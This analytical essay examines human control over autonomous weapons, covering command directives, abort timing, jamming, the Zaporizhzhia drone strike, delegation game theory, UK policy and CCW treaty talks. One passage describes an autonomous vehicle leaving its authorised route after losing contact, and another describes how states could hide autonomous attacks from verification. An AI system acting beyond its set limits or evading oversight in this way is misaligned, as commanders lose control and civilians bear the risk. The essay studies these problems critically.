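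To prepare a directive, the commander would rehearse the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators. They would slow fast engagements enough for a person to think through each decision, and speed up a long undersea patrol so that its few important events came close together. The directive would record what the system can do, the terrain and weather it is fit for, the missions it may carry out, the risks the commander accepts and who is responsible for each function. During the mission, the machine would compare its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive and take the actions authorised for the one that matched.

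The commander decides what should happen in each scenario, and the machine determines which scenario it is in. The machine may misidentify the scenario or meet one that nobody described. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that reports a truck with 95 percent confidence when the enemy has set up cardboard wheels to fool it. A directive that correctly authorised attacks on military trucks would not prevent that error.

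Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that care directives, her medical precedent, fail to affect the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition changes quickly near the end of life and real cases differ from the ones people discussed. She also cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster. She hopes machines will be easier to plan for than patients, because armed forces can restrict them to a few functions and they will not change their minds.

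The preparation can also become a formality. Devitt argues that a commander who receives only part of the relevant information has not really made the decision, and she warns against box-ticking. In her case study, Australia controls autonomous weapons in stages, covering law, design, testing, strategic guidance, the decision to deploy a weapon and finally the decision to use it, with targeting permissions and rules of engagement. Officials must keep a record that others can audit. Investigators can then find out more easily who decided what, but they cannot tell from the record whether any of the officials foresaw the case that went wrong.

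Devitt argues that if the use of an autonomous weapon is justified in a particular case, a directive should set out why. She doesn't claim that a directive makes such a weapon acceptable.

### Command in place of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) make a different proposal under the same title as Devitt's chapter, *Meaningful Human Command*. They argue that control in the usual sense defeats the purpose of autonomy, because a machine that needs constant supervision loses its speed advantage and the enemy can disable it by jamming its radio link. They would instead extend "mission command", in which a commander states a mission's purpose and limits and lets subordinates choose how to carry it out.

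Their fictional example is an unmanned vehicle that takes an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks the one that balances concealment and speed. If leaving the route would add more than 5 percent to the journey, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. It slows down to raise less dust, which needs no permission because it adds only 2 to 3 percent. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle reports this, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

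Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as initiative a commander would expect from a human subordinate. That is reasonable in an evacuation, since waiting for an answer could have killed the patient. But the 5 percent limit was meant to bring the commander into larger decisions, and it stopped doing so when the link failed. A weapon that behaved this way could attack outside its limits whenever it lost contact. Its orders would need to keep it within those limits until contact returned, because a weapon searching for targets can usually hold fire without endangering anyone nearby, although its own side may lose an opportunity or even troops.

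The proposal is meant to cover all military AI, including weapons, but its only worked example involves no attack. Hepworth and colleagues also acknowledge that how people and machines could reach a shared understanding of a mission is an open research problem. A human subordinate who loses contact can consider what the commander would have wanted, while a machine has only the version of that intent that engineers encoded.

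### Calling off an attack, and rules for staff and screens

With an abort function, a person decides whether to stop an attack and leaves the rest to the machine. This fails if the person doesn't notice a problem in time or cannot get a signal to the weapon. In a hypothetical case, a munition starts its final dive 600 metres from the target at 60 metres per second, so the operator has ten seconds to stop it. If the operator takes eight seconds to notice an error and decide, and the signal takes one, only one second is left. If the link breaks, the weapon carries on or breaks off, depending on how its designers programmed it.

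Amoroso and Tamburrini add that automation bias is worse when a person's only role is to override a machine's decisions. They also warn that supervision does not stop armed forces from building faster and faster offensive weapons, which would leave supervisors with only the "illusion" of control.

Staffing rules can protect the time an operator needs to examine each request. A commander might cap the number of drones per person, require two people to approve an attack, or disable the approval button for the first thirty seconds. But an operator can wait out the thirty seconds without examining anything, and the software still determines which requests appear and when. Such rules are most likely to fail in a crisis, when requests pile up and the commander has the strongest reason to waive them.

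*How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?*, from the Lieber Institute, observes that design matters because the operator becomes involved only after a weapon has been designed and can influence it only in ways the design allows. In an earlier report, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini would require designers to give operators understandable information and an explanation of why the system proposes an action. They admit that current machine learning often can't provide this, and they consider weapons that lack it incompatible with meaningful control. For defences that must react in a split second, they suggest a simpler display that colours each incoming object by how closely it resembles a known projectile.

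### Why the moment of attack matters

Bode and Watts set their conditions for meaningful control at the point of use because they consider control there decisive. The argument is that people making earlier decisions cannot foresee the particular situation in which a weapon strikes. Estonia and Finland told the CCW that "the most critical point" is the last interaction between a person and a weapon before the weapon delivers force. Brazil likewise argued that most obligations under the law of war concern the use of a weapon, particularly the decision to engage.

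Amoroso and Tamburrini use Johannes Himmelreich's definition of control to explain the problem. A commander controls an outcome if there is an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if the commander gave the order and would not occur otherwise. To claim this kind of control, the commander must be confident that the battlefield resembles the picture on which the order was based. That confidence falls as people move, the enemy tries to do the unexpected, and other machines react.

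This is a good argument against relying on plans alone, but it doesn't show that control at the point of use is always decisive. The F-16 pilot above the clouds could not have seen a bus pull up outside the compound. A person at the point of use improves on the plan only if the situation may have changed since the last check and that person can see the change.

### An empty sea and a crowded city

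How quickly an earlier check goes out of date depends on how many people, vehicles or vessels enter the area. If they arrive at random, the chance that nobody new has come is:

*P* = e^(−*k* × *t*)

Here *k* is the average number of newcomers per hour and *t* is the number of hours since the last check. The next table uses illustrative figures. On average, one vessel enters a remote stretch of sea every ten hours, and one person or vehicle enters a city district every ten seconds. The software mistakes 5 percent of newcomers for targets.

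| Setting | Time since the check | Chance that nobody new has come | Chance of mistaking at least one newcomer for a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea | 1 hour | 90 percent | 0.5 percent |
| Sea | 9 hours | 41 percent | 4 percent |
| City | 1 minute | 0.2 percent | 26 percent |
| City | 1 hour | Almost zero | Almost 100 percent |

If a commander at sea has just checked the area and limits the weapon to an hour, defenders of distributed control are right that the commander has made nearly all the decisions that matter and that an operator watching the attack would add little. If the weapon can search for nine hours, as the Harpy NG can, another vessel will more likely than not enter the area after the check, and the case for a further human check is much stronger.

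Bode and Watts are right about the city, where the commander's check is out of date within seconds. To match the risk of an hour at sea, the software could mistake only one newcomer in 72,000 for a target. The table understates the risk in the city because it assumes that the software correctly identifies everyone who was there at the start.

The difference comes from the traffic, not the water, so a busy shipping lane may be more like a city. Planners can choose a bunker under a city street as a target well in advance because it will remain a bunker, but someone still has to check for passers-by shortly before the strike.

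The objection to the forecast is therefore strongest where armed forces use autonomous weapons briefly, in quiet places and against distinctive targets. But Watts and Bode expect these weapons to take on more complex tasks, and manufacturers already market loitering munitions for fighting in cities.

### Matching control to the weapon and the setting

Amoroso and Tamburrini turn this kind of difference into rules. The Dutch government argues that commanders can exercise enough control in a "wider loop", when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider this too permissive, but they also reject a ban on all autonomy because it would outlaw defences such as Iron Dome. In their view, human control has to prevent mistakes, keep someone accountable and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about life and death. How much control this takes depends on what the weapon is for, where it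 operates and how it works. The table uses the levels of Sharkey's scale.

| Use | Minimum human control |
|---|---|
| Any use for which states have not agreed an exception | A person selects the target or chooses from a program's list (levels 1 and 2) |
| Targets that people chose during planning | A person confirms that nothing relevant has changed and approves the attack (level 3) |
| People or crewed targets where there are no civilians, such as on the high seas or in a desert | A person approves the attack (level 3) |
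| Defence against incoming shells and missiles | A person supervises and can override the system (level 4) |

They rule out level 5, in which humans have no role after activation, unless the limits on space and time are so tight that a person has clearly chosen the target. Weapons that loiter, learn or operate in swarms should generally need more control, because their behaviour is harder to predict.

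Even on an empty sea, then, a person would have to approve an attack on a crewed ship, so that someone can check whether the crew has surrendered or is too badly hurt to fight. The law protects such crews, and a commander giving orders earlier could not know whether this would apply. My table of newcomers leaves out these changes because it counts only people who arrive, not people already there whose status changes.

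The strictest part of the scheme is its default, under which the higher levels apply unless states agree on an exception. Under the American directive, by contrast, senior officials can override the policy. Amoroso and Tamburrini rely on training and design to keep approval from becoming a formality.

### Equipment that gives operators more to judge with

Technology can also strengthen control at the point of use, as with the infrared camera added to the French air defence system Crotale. Amoroso and Tamburrini distinguish devices that extend human senses, as this camera does, from sensors whose algorithms infer what an object is. A picture gives the crew evidence they can use to question an algorithm's conclusion.

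A camera raises *v* in the earlier formula for the catch rate, where *v* is the share of examined errors that the available evidence reveals. If *v* rises from 40 to 80 percent and nothing else changes, the crew catches twice as many errors. But looking at a picture takes time, and a crew with only a few seconds may examine fewer targets. Watts and Bode's catalogue lists the camera but gives no data on how often it has led a crew to hold fire.

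Orders set before a mission, such as rules of engagement, can return the choice of target to a person, as happened with the British Brimstone missile. Its first version worked only in an autonomous mode, in which the missile searches for targets inside a "kill box" that the operator has designated. Amoroso and Tamburrini report that this was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force urgently ordered a modification that lets a person select the target with a laser. The newer version can still work autonomously, so operators could lose that choice if the rules changed.

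## Why armed forces delegate more and what rules hold them back

Better AI can reduce human control only if an armed force buys the software, allows its crews to use it, and writes rules of engagement that let a machine select targets. It can stop at any of these steps. One reason to delegate is the need for speed, as in air defence. Jamming, a shortage of people and fear of rivals are also reasons, and they apply even when speed doesn't matter, such as when a slow drone attacks a parked lorry.

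### When jamming cuts the link

The operator of a remotely piloted drone sees its video and steers it by radio. If the enemy jams the signal, the drone has to turn back, crash or continue without its operator. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control.

Jamming can make a mediocre autonomous drone attractive. In a hypothetical example, remotely operated drones with a working link hit the right target in 80 of every 100 flights and the wrong object in 2. If jamming cuts the link, they hit nothing. Autonomous drones don't need a link, so even under jamming they hit the right target in 40 of every 100 flights and the wrong object in 10.

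| Flights with a working link | Piloted drones: right and wrong hits | Autonomous drones: right and wrong hits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 80 and 2 | 40 and 10 |
| 50 percent | 40 and 1 | 40 and 10 |
| 30 percent | 24 and 0.6 | 40 and 10 |

The software is the same in every row. A commander who counts only right hits will switch to autonomous drones once jamming cuts more than half the links. When 30 percent of the links survive, switching adds 16 right hits and more than 9 wrong ones. A commander who adds one point for each right hit and subtracts two for each wrong one would still prefer pilots, by 22.8 points to 20.

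Some ways of coping with jamming leave the choice of target to a person. Outlook India (2026) points out that a drone can navigate without guidance and still need an operator to approve its target. It cites a new generation of Ukrainian interceptor drones that guide themselves after an operator selects an incoming drone and orders the attack. But the operator has to see the target before the link fails, which may be impossible if jamming covers the whole area around the target.

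Jamming may also mislead a drone that chooses its own target. On 7 May 2026 two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility struck one in Latvia instead, which Ukraine blamed on Russian electronic interference. According to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, the Latvian military discussed the theory that the drones had locked on to the wrong facility by themselves, possibly because of jamming. Nobody has confirmed this, but it would mean that jamming can both encourage delegation and make it more dangerous.

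### The strike at Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded, killing three civilians, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. Kramer (2026), in the New York Times investigation *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that people had programmed the drone to fly to that station. Once it was close, it selected its exact target without human input, most likely propane tanks, according to the drone experts and Ukrainian military officials he interviewed. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told him it would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

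Investigators found that the drones used in Zaporizhzhia had cameras but no antennas, and each carried a Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, adds that the fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The computer was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could view the terrain images it used for navigation. They said its code also revealed what kinds of target the drone could recognise.

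The missing antenna and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone at the end, but they don't show that it chose a target, because a drone flying to stored coordinates needs no antenna either. The evidence that it chose one comes mainly from the code, which only the Ukrainian side has described. The reporters photographed the computers inside two other, unexploded drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model from the pictures. The article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, and Russia has not publicly confirmed that it uses autonomous targeting. Bondar called the Nvidia module the best proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, which is a more cautious claim than saying this drone picked out propane tanks.

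Even if the Ukrainian account is right, it is unclear how much the delegation contributed to the deaths. The drone hit a wall, so it killed people without reaching the target it had selected. Local air defence officials say Russia has been aiming these drones at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres. A pilot with the same orders might have killed the same people, but might also have seen Bubynets running and turned away, a possibility the drone's makers had removed.

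War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) overstates the drone's autonomy by describing it as a weapon with no human involvement. People chose the city, the petrol station and the kinds of object the software would look for. In the previous section's terms, they put the weapon in a very small box, but this limit protected nobody because they had picked a place full of civilians.

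Accounts also differ on how new such weapons are. Meduza says that until now both sides had used machine vision on a large scale only in the last stage of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target. The Financial Times says Ukraine's Saker Scout drone already finds and strikes infantry and 47 preset categories of military equipment. Both accounts could be true if Ukraine uses the drone's autonomous mode only occasionally. Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov says the country has also tested drones in occupied Crimea that select their own targets. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

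### Too few people

Drone pilots have become prime targets in Ukraine, Kramer writes, and a fully autonomous drone doesn't need a pilot. Autonomy also lets a force fly more drones with the same number of people, but only if it has more drones than its pilots can fly. For example, if a force has 1,000 pilots who each work eight hours a day, and a flight takes half an hour, they can fly 16,000 drones a day. If launching an autonomous drone takes a soldier only five minutes, the same 1,000 people can launch 96,000. A force that receives 10,000 drones a day gains no extra flights from autonomy, though it may lose fewer pilots. A force that receives 50,000 has to train more than 2,000 additional pilots, leave drones in storage or let the drones fly themselves.

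The UK government says in *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) that it inherited an army in a recruitment crisis, and it commits more than £5 billion to autonomous systems over four years. But the plan also reports that 980 more people joined the army than left it in the year to March 2026, and that the number of regular sailors and marines rose by 1.1 percent. The government is spending more on autonomy while its staffing improves, so the shortage is probably not its main motive. The plan puts more emphasis on lessons from Ukraine and on outpacing adversaries.

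Some automation saves staff without delegating the use of force. Ward reports in *UK military to deploy AI-driven drones and robots in battlefield role* that Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review highlights the value of drones that can keep up surveillance while their operators rest. But if such a drone is armed and finds a target during that time, the commander needs either someone awake to decide whether to attack or a rule that lets the drone act.

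The Royal Navy's staffing decisions now could affect human control in 2050. From the early 2030s, it wants a crewed vessel to control uncrewed missile and radar ships, and together these would eventually replace destroyers due to retire from 2035. Warships often serve for decades, so some of these may still be at sea in 2050. Because the missile ships have no crew, a person can approve a launch only through the link to the crewed vessel. If an enemy jams that link, the navy will face the same choice as the drone pilots in Ukraine, but with much larger weapons.

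### Fear that a rival will delegate first

Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to have a person choose every target (restrain) or let machines choose (delegate). The payoffs in the table are illustrative, and each cell lists A's first.

| | B restrains | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A delegates** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by delegating and 3 by restraining. If B delegates, A gets 1 by delegating and 0 by restraining. Whatever B does, A does better by delegating, and the same is true of B. Both therefore delegate and get 1, although each would get 3 if both restrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

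Restraint can become stable if there is a penalty for delegating alone. Allies might refuse to share weapons, or the machines might hit the state's own troops. If the penalty reduces the lone delegator's payoff from 4 to 2, each state prefers to restrain as long as the other does. It still prefers to delegate if the other delegates, so with these payoffs it should restrain only if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. If the penalty also applies when both states delegate, each gets −1 in that case, and restraint is the better choice whatever the other does.

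Restraint can also last without such a price if the two states face each other year after year and each would respond to cheating by delegating permanently. A cheater gains 1 point a year until the other side finds out, and then loses 2 points a year compared with continued restraint. Restraint pays if:

δ^*n* ≥ 1/3

Here δ is how much a state values next year's payoff compared with this year's, and *n* is the number of years that cheating stays hidden. If δ is 0.8, restraint is stable when the other side discovers cheating within four years, but not when it takes five. A state that fears defeat within months cares much less about next year. If its δ is 0.3, restraint is unstable even if the other side discovers cheating after one year.

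British officials often reason as if rivals had already decided to delegate lethal force to machines. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". According to Westminster Brief, an MP quoted a similar warning from the Strategic Defence Review that competitors are unlikely to keep to common ethical standards. A witness before a UK parliamentary committee compared war with high-speed financial trading, where a millisecond's delay can cost a firm hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The witness said that a regulator can impose rules on every financial firm, but nobody can do the same in war.

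If these officials are right about their rivals, the table shows no reason for them to hold back. But the table rests on the assumption that delegating brings an advantage, which is doubtful when the machines often hit the wrong target. Fear that a rival will delegate can also lead the rival to do so. Carns wanted Britain to have the "ability" to remove the person when necessary, as a precaution. A rival that learns of that ability can't tell whether Britain intends to use it, and may develop the same ability.

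### How far British policy bends

Carns made his remarks after a drone conference in Latvia in May 2026, when the Financial Times reported that ministers were re-examining the principle that people should always choose the targets of lethal weapons. He said there must always be a human in the loop, but forces had to be able to remove the human from the loop in exceptional circumstances. He insisted this was consistent with existing policy.

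He may have been right, because that policy requires less than the principle does. The 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but it does not specify which contexts require a person to choose the target. In 2024 the government told the UN that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. It defined them as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. By that definition, a weapon that picks its own targets is not fully autonomous as long as officials consider the human involvement appropriate and someone remains responsible.

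The government kept the phrase after the debate. Its Defence Investment Plan promised a new policy framework on the responsible use of AI. War on the Rocks reports that a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, then signed a deal in August that lets Britain train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, and announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy in September. After the November talks in Geneva, the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that there must be human involvement when forces use weapons that detect, select and engage targets, according to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*. He too used the words "context-appropriate". The written rule remains, but it would permit much of what Carns described.

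### When practice becomes the standard

Bode, Huelss and Watts argue that military practice shapes norms as well as following them, so standards of human control can fall without anyone deciding to lower them. Engineers design a weapon so that a person only supervises it, crews train on it, and commanders use it for years. A small human role then comes to seem normal and appropriate, and governments treat it as an acceptable form of human control. Bode's main example is air defence, where few governments have objected to automatic modes.

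In his interview, for example, Carns defended more autonomy partly by pointing out that some British missiles can already "fly forward and identify targets and strike them". If nobody objected to those missiles, it is harder to object to the next weapon. But he also mentioned adversaries, and he may have looked for a precedent after making up his mind, so one interview is not enough to separate these influences.

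Researchers could test Bode's claim using what states have said in the CCW since 2014. They would score each statement by how much human control the state demanded, then compare states that acquired a new automatic weapon with similar states that did not. If Bode is right, the first group lowered its demands after acquiring the weapon. The order matters because a government that already accepts less control is also more likely to acquire such weapons.

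An experiment could help identify the cause. Researchers could ask several hundred officers how much an operator should have to do before a new drone attacks, after telling a randomly chosen half that navies have used automatic guns since 1980. If that half accepted a smaller role for the operator, reading about existing practice would have changed their standard, though perhaps only briefly. If they didn't, supporters of the theory would have to explain why decades of practice affect governments but not the people who use the weapons.

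After more than forty years of automatic air defence, most governments still want rules for autonomous weapons. Lord Coaker, a British defence minister, told Parliament that the United Kingdom and 161 other states had voted for a UN resolution on these weapons in November 2024. This seems to count against Bode, but her argument is about how much control governments consider appropriate, and a state can vote for rules while accepting very little human control. The text of any future agreement would therefore be better evidence than the number of votes.

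### What national rules require

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. It requires appropriate human judgement and sets out reviews for systems that could attack unintended targets. It does not ban autonomous weapons, and Outlook India notes that it doesn't guarantee the same degree of human involvement in every American system. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. Semafor reported in June 2026 that the United States was pushing to field fully autonomous weapons, although a senior special operations officer warned that troops must be "careful" that AI delivers violence only where they intend it.

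Other governments also promise human control in terms open to interpretation. The table gives their statements as reported by Outlook India and the Financial Times.

| Government | What it has said | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Weapons must allow appropriate human judgement over the use of force | How much judgement, and how long before the attack |
| United Kingdom | Human involvement must suit the context | When a person has to choose the target |
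| China | Human primacy must hold, and weapons must stay under human control | What counts as control |
| Israel | Analysts identify targets, officers approve them and commanders decide | How carefully anyone checks |

Vague rules can still have effects. The British rules of engagement that led to the modified Brimstone missile worked because the same government wrote them, trained the crews and paid for the modification, and because the enemy in Afghanistan could not jam the missile or shoot back with anything similar. A government fighting an equally capable enemy may find it easier to change its rules than to modify its weapons to comply with them.

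### What states agreed in 2026

The CCW's group of governmental experts has had a mandate since 2023 to reach consensus on the elements of an international agreement, without deciding in advance whether it will be binding. An earlier draft called for "appropriate human judgement and control", according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. It did not ban autonomous weapons that target people, though Article 36 considers such a ban critical. France, Germany and 40 other states still declared the draft ready for negotiation, but the United Kingdom did not join them.

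In September 2026 the experts reached consensus on a set of elements and again left the legal form open. In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a resolution calling for states to negotiate an instrument. The General Assembly votes by majority, so a few opponents cannot block a resolution, but its resolutions do not bind states as a treaty does.

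The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. It gave the experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 they are to recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument remained open, according to the Turkish news outlet Anews. The ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity.

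The ICRC wants a treaty on autonomous weapons because people cannot reliably predict or limit what some of them will do, which makes it hard to protect civilians. The treaty would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. The UN human rights office adds that machines may be unable to make the complex assessments the law requires, that it may be unclear who is accountable, and that armed groups and criminals could get hold of weapons that target people. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a December post on the ICRC's blog, argues that states urgently need to revisit a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

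The United States and Russia opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, according to Anews. Governments that resist new obligations generally argue that existing humanitarian law is sufficient because it already applies to autonomous weapons. The British government held this view in 2024. The Earl of Minto, then a defence minister, said that states that ignore the law could use a definition of autonomous weapons to constrain those that obey it, and called a swift new agreement "a gift to our adversaries", according to Computer Weekly's *Lords split over UK government approach to autonomous weapons* (2024).

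Minto's worry is a version of the game above in which only one player keeps the treaty. It is a serious objection to a treaty that nobody can verify. The claim that existing law is enough is weaker, because states disagree about what that law requires when nobody knows in advance which object a weapon will strike. By November 2026 Britain had joined the consensus on preparing an instrument, though this does not commit it to a binding one.

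Support for a treaty may be less solid than the 163 votes suggest. Stop Killer Robots, the campaign coalition, counted just over 95 states that spoke in favour of one during the review conference. The two numbers come from different forums, and some states that voted yes in New York may have stayed silent in Geneva. Voting for a resolution also demands little of a country that neither makes such weapons nor expects to buy them.

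States also differ on more than whether to have a treaty. SIPRI (2025) found that they weigh many considerations they seldom express in the multilateral debate, which can make it look falsely like a yes-or-no question. India, for instance, would rather regulate the use and effects of autonomous weapons than impose a blanket ban on military AI. A text's provisions on area, duration and targets could matter as much as whether it is legally binding. For example, a binding protocol that required only "appropriate" control might change less than a voluntary code with a one-hour limit that armies put into their training.

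### How much rules could change by 2050

There is enough time for a treaty. If the experts recommended a binding protocol in 2028 and states took five years to negotiate and ratify it, the rules would apply for 17 years before 2050. Getting every CCW member to agree is harder, because a single state can block a text under consensus. The wording therefore tends to weaken until the most reluctant state can accept it. Stephen Doughty, a British foreign office minister, defended consensus in 2025, arguing that conclusions everyone shares will have the most meaningful impact. He has a point, since a strict treaty without the main military powers would not cover most of the advanced weapons.

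States could negotiate a treaty through the General Assembly instead of the CCW, as Stop Killer Robots has suggested. A group of states similarly banned anti-personnel mines through a separate treaty in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all worried about Russia, decided to leave. A ban outside the CCW could still reduce the number of countries that buy and use autonomous weapons, and make their use more embarrassing for the rest. But the landmine treaty lost members where the threat of war was greatest, which is also where armed forces have the strongest reasons to delegate.

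Limits on delegation are also hard to verify. An inspector can count missiles or measure the size of a warhead, but a drone that waits for human approval can be made to attack without it by changing a setting. Reading the code would not be enough, because the owner can install a new version once the inspector has left. States also have good reason to hide the code, since a rival who knows how a drone recognises lorries can learn how to disguise them.

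Investigators can sometimes tell afterwards whether a drone attacked autonomously. At Zaporizhzhia the clues were a missing antenna and an unencrypted computer. A manufacturer could easily remove both by encrypting the computer and fitting an antenna that the drone doesn't use during the attack. In the repeated game, restraint broke down when cheating stayed hidden for five years. A state that took these precautions might hide its cheating for longer, especially if it used the autonomous mode only where the other side could not collect the wreckage.

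Some rules would be easier to check than a general duty of human control. Outsiders can use a drone's size and fuel to estimate how long it can search, and its warhead to estimate whether it was designed to attack people or tanks. A treaty could limit those features in weapons that can select targets. It could also require each weapon to keep a sealed record of who approved an attack and when, although outsiders could check the record only if the weapon's owner handed it over. These rules would still allow many autonomous attacks, but violations would be harder to deny.

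International rules will probably have little effect on a war between well-armed states that jam each other's communication links, unless someone finds a better way to verify software. They could do more in campaigns like the American one against Iran in 2026, where the attacker mostly set its own pace. Such an attacker has time to have someone examine each target before the attack, and its own lawyers and officers can enforce a rule requiring this without foreign inspectors.

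## How forecasts to 2050 are made and how far to trust them

In 2021, Watts and Bode forecast 29 years ahead from a few sources, mainly their own air defence study. For advances in AI more generally, they cite a 2017 web article with predictions by Toby Walsh, a professor at the University of New South Wales. Walsh expected autonomous systems to dominate roads and healthcare by 2050, and robots to have better ball skills than human footballers. For their doubts about general AI, they cite Fjelland's 2020 paper *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*. They write only that general AI faces much greater technical obstacles than narrow AI, which is a weaker claim than the paper's title.

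Walsh may be right, but a robot that never misses a penalty isn't evidence of how long an officer will spend checking a target. Fjelland's paper is about general AI, which this forecast leaves out. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the trend in air defence. That trend is uneven, and extrapolating it predicts very little change. Response times fell by about a second in the 33 years between Goalkeeper and MANTIS. A similar fall over the following 33 years would give three to four seconds in 2045, which would make little difference to an operator who can't deliberate in five.

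The condition "if current trends continue" also makes the forecast hard to refute. If control stopped shrinking in 2030, Watts and Bode could fairly reply that the trend had not continued. Without a probability or a measure of control, nobody could judge in 2050 whether the forecast was right.

### Essays that extend a trend

An essay that extends a present trend is the easiest kind of forecast to make. *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (Adams, 2001), one such essay in the US Army War College's journal, mentions in its title the same decline that Watts and Bode forecast twenty years later. If both essays extend the same trend, their agreement adds little evidence.

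The evidence for that decline in the 25 years since then is mixed. Software now proposes targets faster than any staff could find them by hand, and some drones appear to choose their own. But the US Army made Patriot crews ask for outside permission after 2003, and the Royal Air Force had the Brimstone missile changed so that a person could select its target. Nobody can show whether human control rose or fell overall, because nobody specified what to count.

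Forecasters have also been wrong about people becoming unimportant in war. In *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, Herr (2015) writes that analysts were already arguing in the 1960s that human performance would matter much less in future combat, and considers such claims exaggerated. This is a useful warning, but performance is different from control, and people's actions can matter a great deal even when they have little control. In 2003, for example, one misunderstood order at a Patriot headquarters led to the loss of an F-18.

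### A roadmap to 2047

Official roadmaps are more detailed, and the organisations that write them can fund the developments they forecast. The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) sets out several phases, the last of which runs from fiscal year 2025 to 2047 and leads to full autonomy. By then, the Air Force expected drones to refuel in the air, fly in swarms and engage targets automatically. People would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring certain decisions as machines carried them out.

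The Air Force also predicted that by 2047 technology would cut the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act) to microseconds or nanoseconds. Only the calculations could be that fast. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a weapon system could not receive a radar echo from an object one metre away in that time, let alone fire at it.

The plan treated what drones could do separately from what commanders would let them do, and it was more careful than the 2021 forecast about the latter. The Air Force wrote that machines could make lethal decisions only if political and military leaders first resolved the legal and ethical questions, including when to use such machines, what limits to set and who would be responsible for mistakes. Commanders would choose the level of autonomy for each type of mission, and sometimes for each phase, and people could override the machine at any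 moment.

The plan's final phase began only in October 2024, so its main prediction is still open, but the early targets give some idea of how it fared. The Air Force aimed to have better controls by September 2010 that would let one pilot and four sensor operators run up to four large drones at once on undemanding flights. It had already flown thousands of combat hours with one crew controlling several aircraft. Yet *Keeping the Human Involved*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that when the Air Force later released a plan for small drones, Colonel Brandon Baker still described one pilot controlling a fleet as something for the future. He added that a human would continue to make the decisions about airstrikes.

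In February 2014 the US Air Force's *RPA Vector* replaced a 38-year roadmap, then less than five years old, with one that looked ahead only to 2038. That doesn't prove the earlier roadmap's predictions wrong, because a roadmap mixes prediction with intention. When an armed force misses one of its own dates, outsiders often can't tell whether the engineers failed, the money ran out or the generals changed their minds.

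### Thirty experts and an imagined war

In March 2015 more than 30 technologists, scientists, military professionals and futurists tried to picture a war in 2050, at a workshop that the University of Maryland organised and the US Army Research Office sponsored. *War of 2050* (Kott, Alberts and Wang, 2015) describes the battlefield they imagined. It is crowded with robots, some as small as insects and others large enough to carry troops. There are fewer soldiers, and technology has improved their bodies and minds. Software agents filter information, assign tasks to sensors and advise commanders, while each side tries to corrupt the other's data.

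Readers could take opposite forecasts about human control from this workshop, depending on which account they read. Summarising the full workshop report, *Visualizing the Tactical Ground Battlefield in the Year 2050* (Kott, Alberts and colleagues, 2015), the Fiscal Times reported that a faster "battle rhythm" would increasingly push people out of decision-making. But in their article, Kott and colleagues write that every system able to apply force will remain under human control.

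The two statements are partly about different things, since people may leave many decisions to machines but keep those about force. More importantly, the reassuring statement depends on Kott and colleagues' assumption that the combatants of 2050 will comply with a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They share the concerns of the many scientists who had called for such a ban in an open letter, and admit that other countries' future positions are unknowable. No such ban is in force, and the states that met in Geneva in November 2026 agreed only to keep working on an instrument. If there is still no ban in 2050, the workshop's forecast of human control will be neither right nor wrong, because its condition will not have been met.

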